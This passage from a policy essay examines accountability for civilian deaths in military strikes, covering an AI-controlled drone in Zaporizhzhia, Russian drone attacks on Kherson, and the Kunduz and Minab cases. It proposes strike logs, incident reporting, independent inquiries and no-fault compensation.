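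Much of the evidence came from the drone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it had no antenna for remote control and carried a small Nvidia computer, both signs that it flew without a pilot. The computer's data was not encrypted, so investigators could examine its pictures of the terrain and the code listing the types of object it would attack. But the wreckage cannot show who ordered the launch, whether they knew how badly the drone avoided buildings, or whether anyone had tested it, and any records of that are in Russia.

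Nvidia confirmed that the computer, which sells for a few hundred dollars, was its product. It said that it does not sell the computer in Russia and cannot track it after sale. The company had far less influence over this strike than a supplier has when it maintains software inside a military headquarters. The people who launched an experimental weapon at a city are best placed to answer for the strike, but no suspect appears to have been named publicly. The response so far has mostly been physical protection, including about 390 kilometres of netting across the city and plastic sheets around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

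### The attacks on Kherson

Russian drone pilots in occupied territory watch people in Kherson through live cameras and attack them. Slugger O'Toole (2026), a Northern Irish current-affairs site, reports that a street trader called Yuriy told the BBC he had held up a handful of garlic to a drone's camera on 4 August to show the pilot that he sold vegetables. He said the drone exploded anyway and wounded him.

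If the accounts are right, a person chose each target, could see who it was and could have turned away. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that such attacks amounted to the crime against humanity of murder and were part of a coordinated state policy. Nearly 150 civilians had died in the ten months it examined. Ukrainian officials now count more than 300 dead and almost 3,000 injured, according to RegioNews' *Дроновий терор на Херсонщині*. Russia denies targeting civilians, and the commission is not a court, but its evidence included more than 300 videos and 600 Telegram posts, many of them published by the attackers.

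In June 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named ten members of Russia's 404th Motor Rifle Regiment as suspects. *Investigation completed into 10 Russian military personnel involved in drone attacks* reports that prosecutors have since filed an indictment with a court. Ukrainian law allows trials in the defendant's absence, while the International Criminal Court normally needs the accused in the courtroom. Neither court can imprison somebody who stays in Russia or Russian-held territory. If the attacks followed a state policy, convicting the ten soldiers would not punish the people who set it.

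### Control, evidence and enforcement

Slugger O'Toole uses Kherson to argue that the problem is now getting the culprits before a court rather than finding out who did what. This is true of Kherson, but accountability failed at different points in the other three cases.

| Case | Human control | Evidence | Consequences so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz | People decided, with bad information | Detailed and largely public | Discipline and payments, no criminal trial |
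| Minab | People reviewed the target, reportedly in a rush | Apparently detailed, but secret | None announced |
| Zaporizhzhia | People reportedly chose the place and software the object | Good on the drone, poor on its users | None known for those who launched it |
| Kherson | Pilots had control throughout | Extensive | Charges against people whom Ukraine cannot arrest |

Human control does not by itself produce accountability. The attacks in Kherson are murder because people control them, yet no one has gone to prison for them. A rule requiring a person to approve every target would not have saved the school in Minab, since people had reviewed the target list.

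Human control is still worth keeping. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups list the erosion of accountability among the dangers of autonomous weapons, and the Zaporizhzhia case partly supports them. If the drone had been piloted, investigators could have looked for a person who watched the target and pressed a button. Instead, they have to find out what its commanders knew about the software beforehand, which is harder to prove from outside. But somebody aimed the drone at the city, so the argument that AI leaves nobody responsible goes too far here.

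### Logs, reports and payments

Compulsory logs would help where evidence is missing. Forces object that a log could reveal intelligence sources or show an enemy which disguises work. That is a good reason not to publish logs in full, but investigators with security clearance can still read them, and a force can publish a long report with the sensitive parts removed, as happened after Kunduz. A law could set a deadline, such as six months, for publishing at least what went wrong, which rules people broke and what will change.

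Storing the vehicle tool's images is cheap. If each takes five megabytes, 10,000 a day add up to about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Staff time costs more, since typing a 15-second reason for each of the 293 flags would take the analyst 73 minutes of the shift. Asking for reasons only for the 103 flags that the analyst confirms would take about 26 minutes, and the software could record everything else automatically.

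Incident reporting would reveal mistakes without relying on journalists to find them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards, and that forces which don't check can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse. Reports should also reach other users of the same software. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and its staff may have the same mistaken expectations of it.

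People will hide their mistakes if every report can end a career. Civil aviation therefore keeps safety investigations separate from decisions about blame. Armed forces can do the same, but they then need a second inquiry to look for fault. The US Army's investigation of an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 shows the difficulty. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* reports that the investigation was meant to establish the facts, not to look for wrongdoing, and that it recommended no discipline. A wounded officer, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked for an outside investigation. The Army has not published its report of nearly 400 pages, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted copy.

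If soldiers and bereaved military families cannot get a full explanation, foreign civilians are unlikely to do better. Outsiders often lack the expertise to judge a targeting decision, as armed forces point out, but military specialists can advise an investigator without being in charge. The investigator should be independent of everyone whose decisions may have contributed to the harm. In the Minab case, Cooper ordered the investigation of his own command, and Hegseth had dismantled most of the civilian-protection units. A general from outside Central Command is independent of Cooper's staff but still serves under Hegseth. An inspector who reports to the legislature would be better placed to criticise both of them.

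State compensation that doesn't require proof of fault would help families while investigations drag on. Most armed forces could afford it. Paying $100,000 for each death in Kunduz would have cost $4.2 million, less than the $5.7 million the Pentagon approved for a new hospital building. Checking claims is harder, particularly in enemy territory. Human Rights Watch could not confirm the number of dead in Minab, where Iran's internet shutdown prevented it from safely interviewing witnesses and relatives. A state could start by paying the families of victims it can verify and keep the fund open for later claims.

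The fund should not require families to stay silent or give up their right to an explanation in order to be paid. It cannot help when the attacking state refuses to pay into it. The Council of Europe set up a register in 2023 where Ukrainians can record their losses from the war, but Russia has not agreed to pay for those losses.
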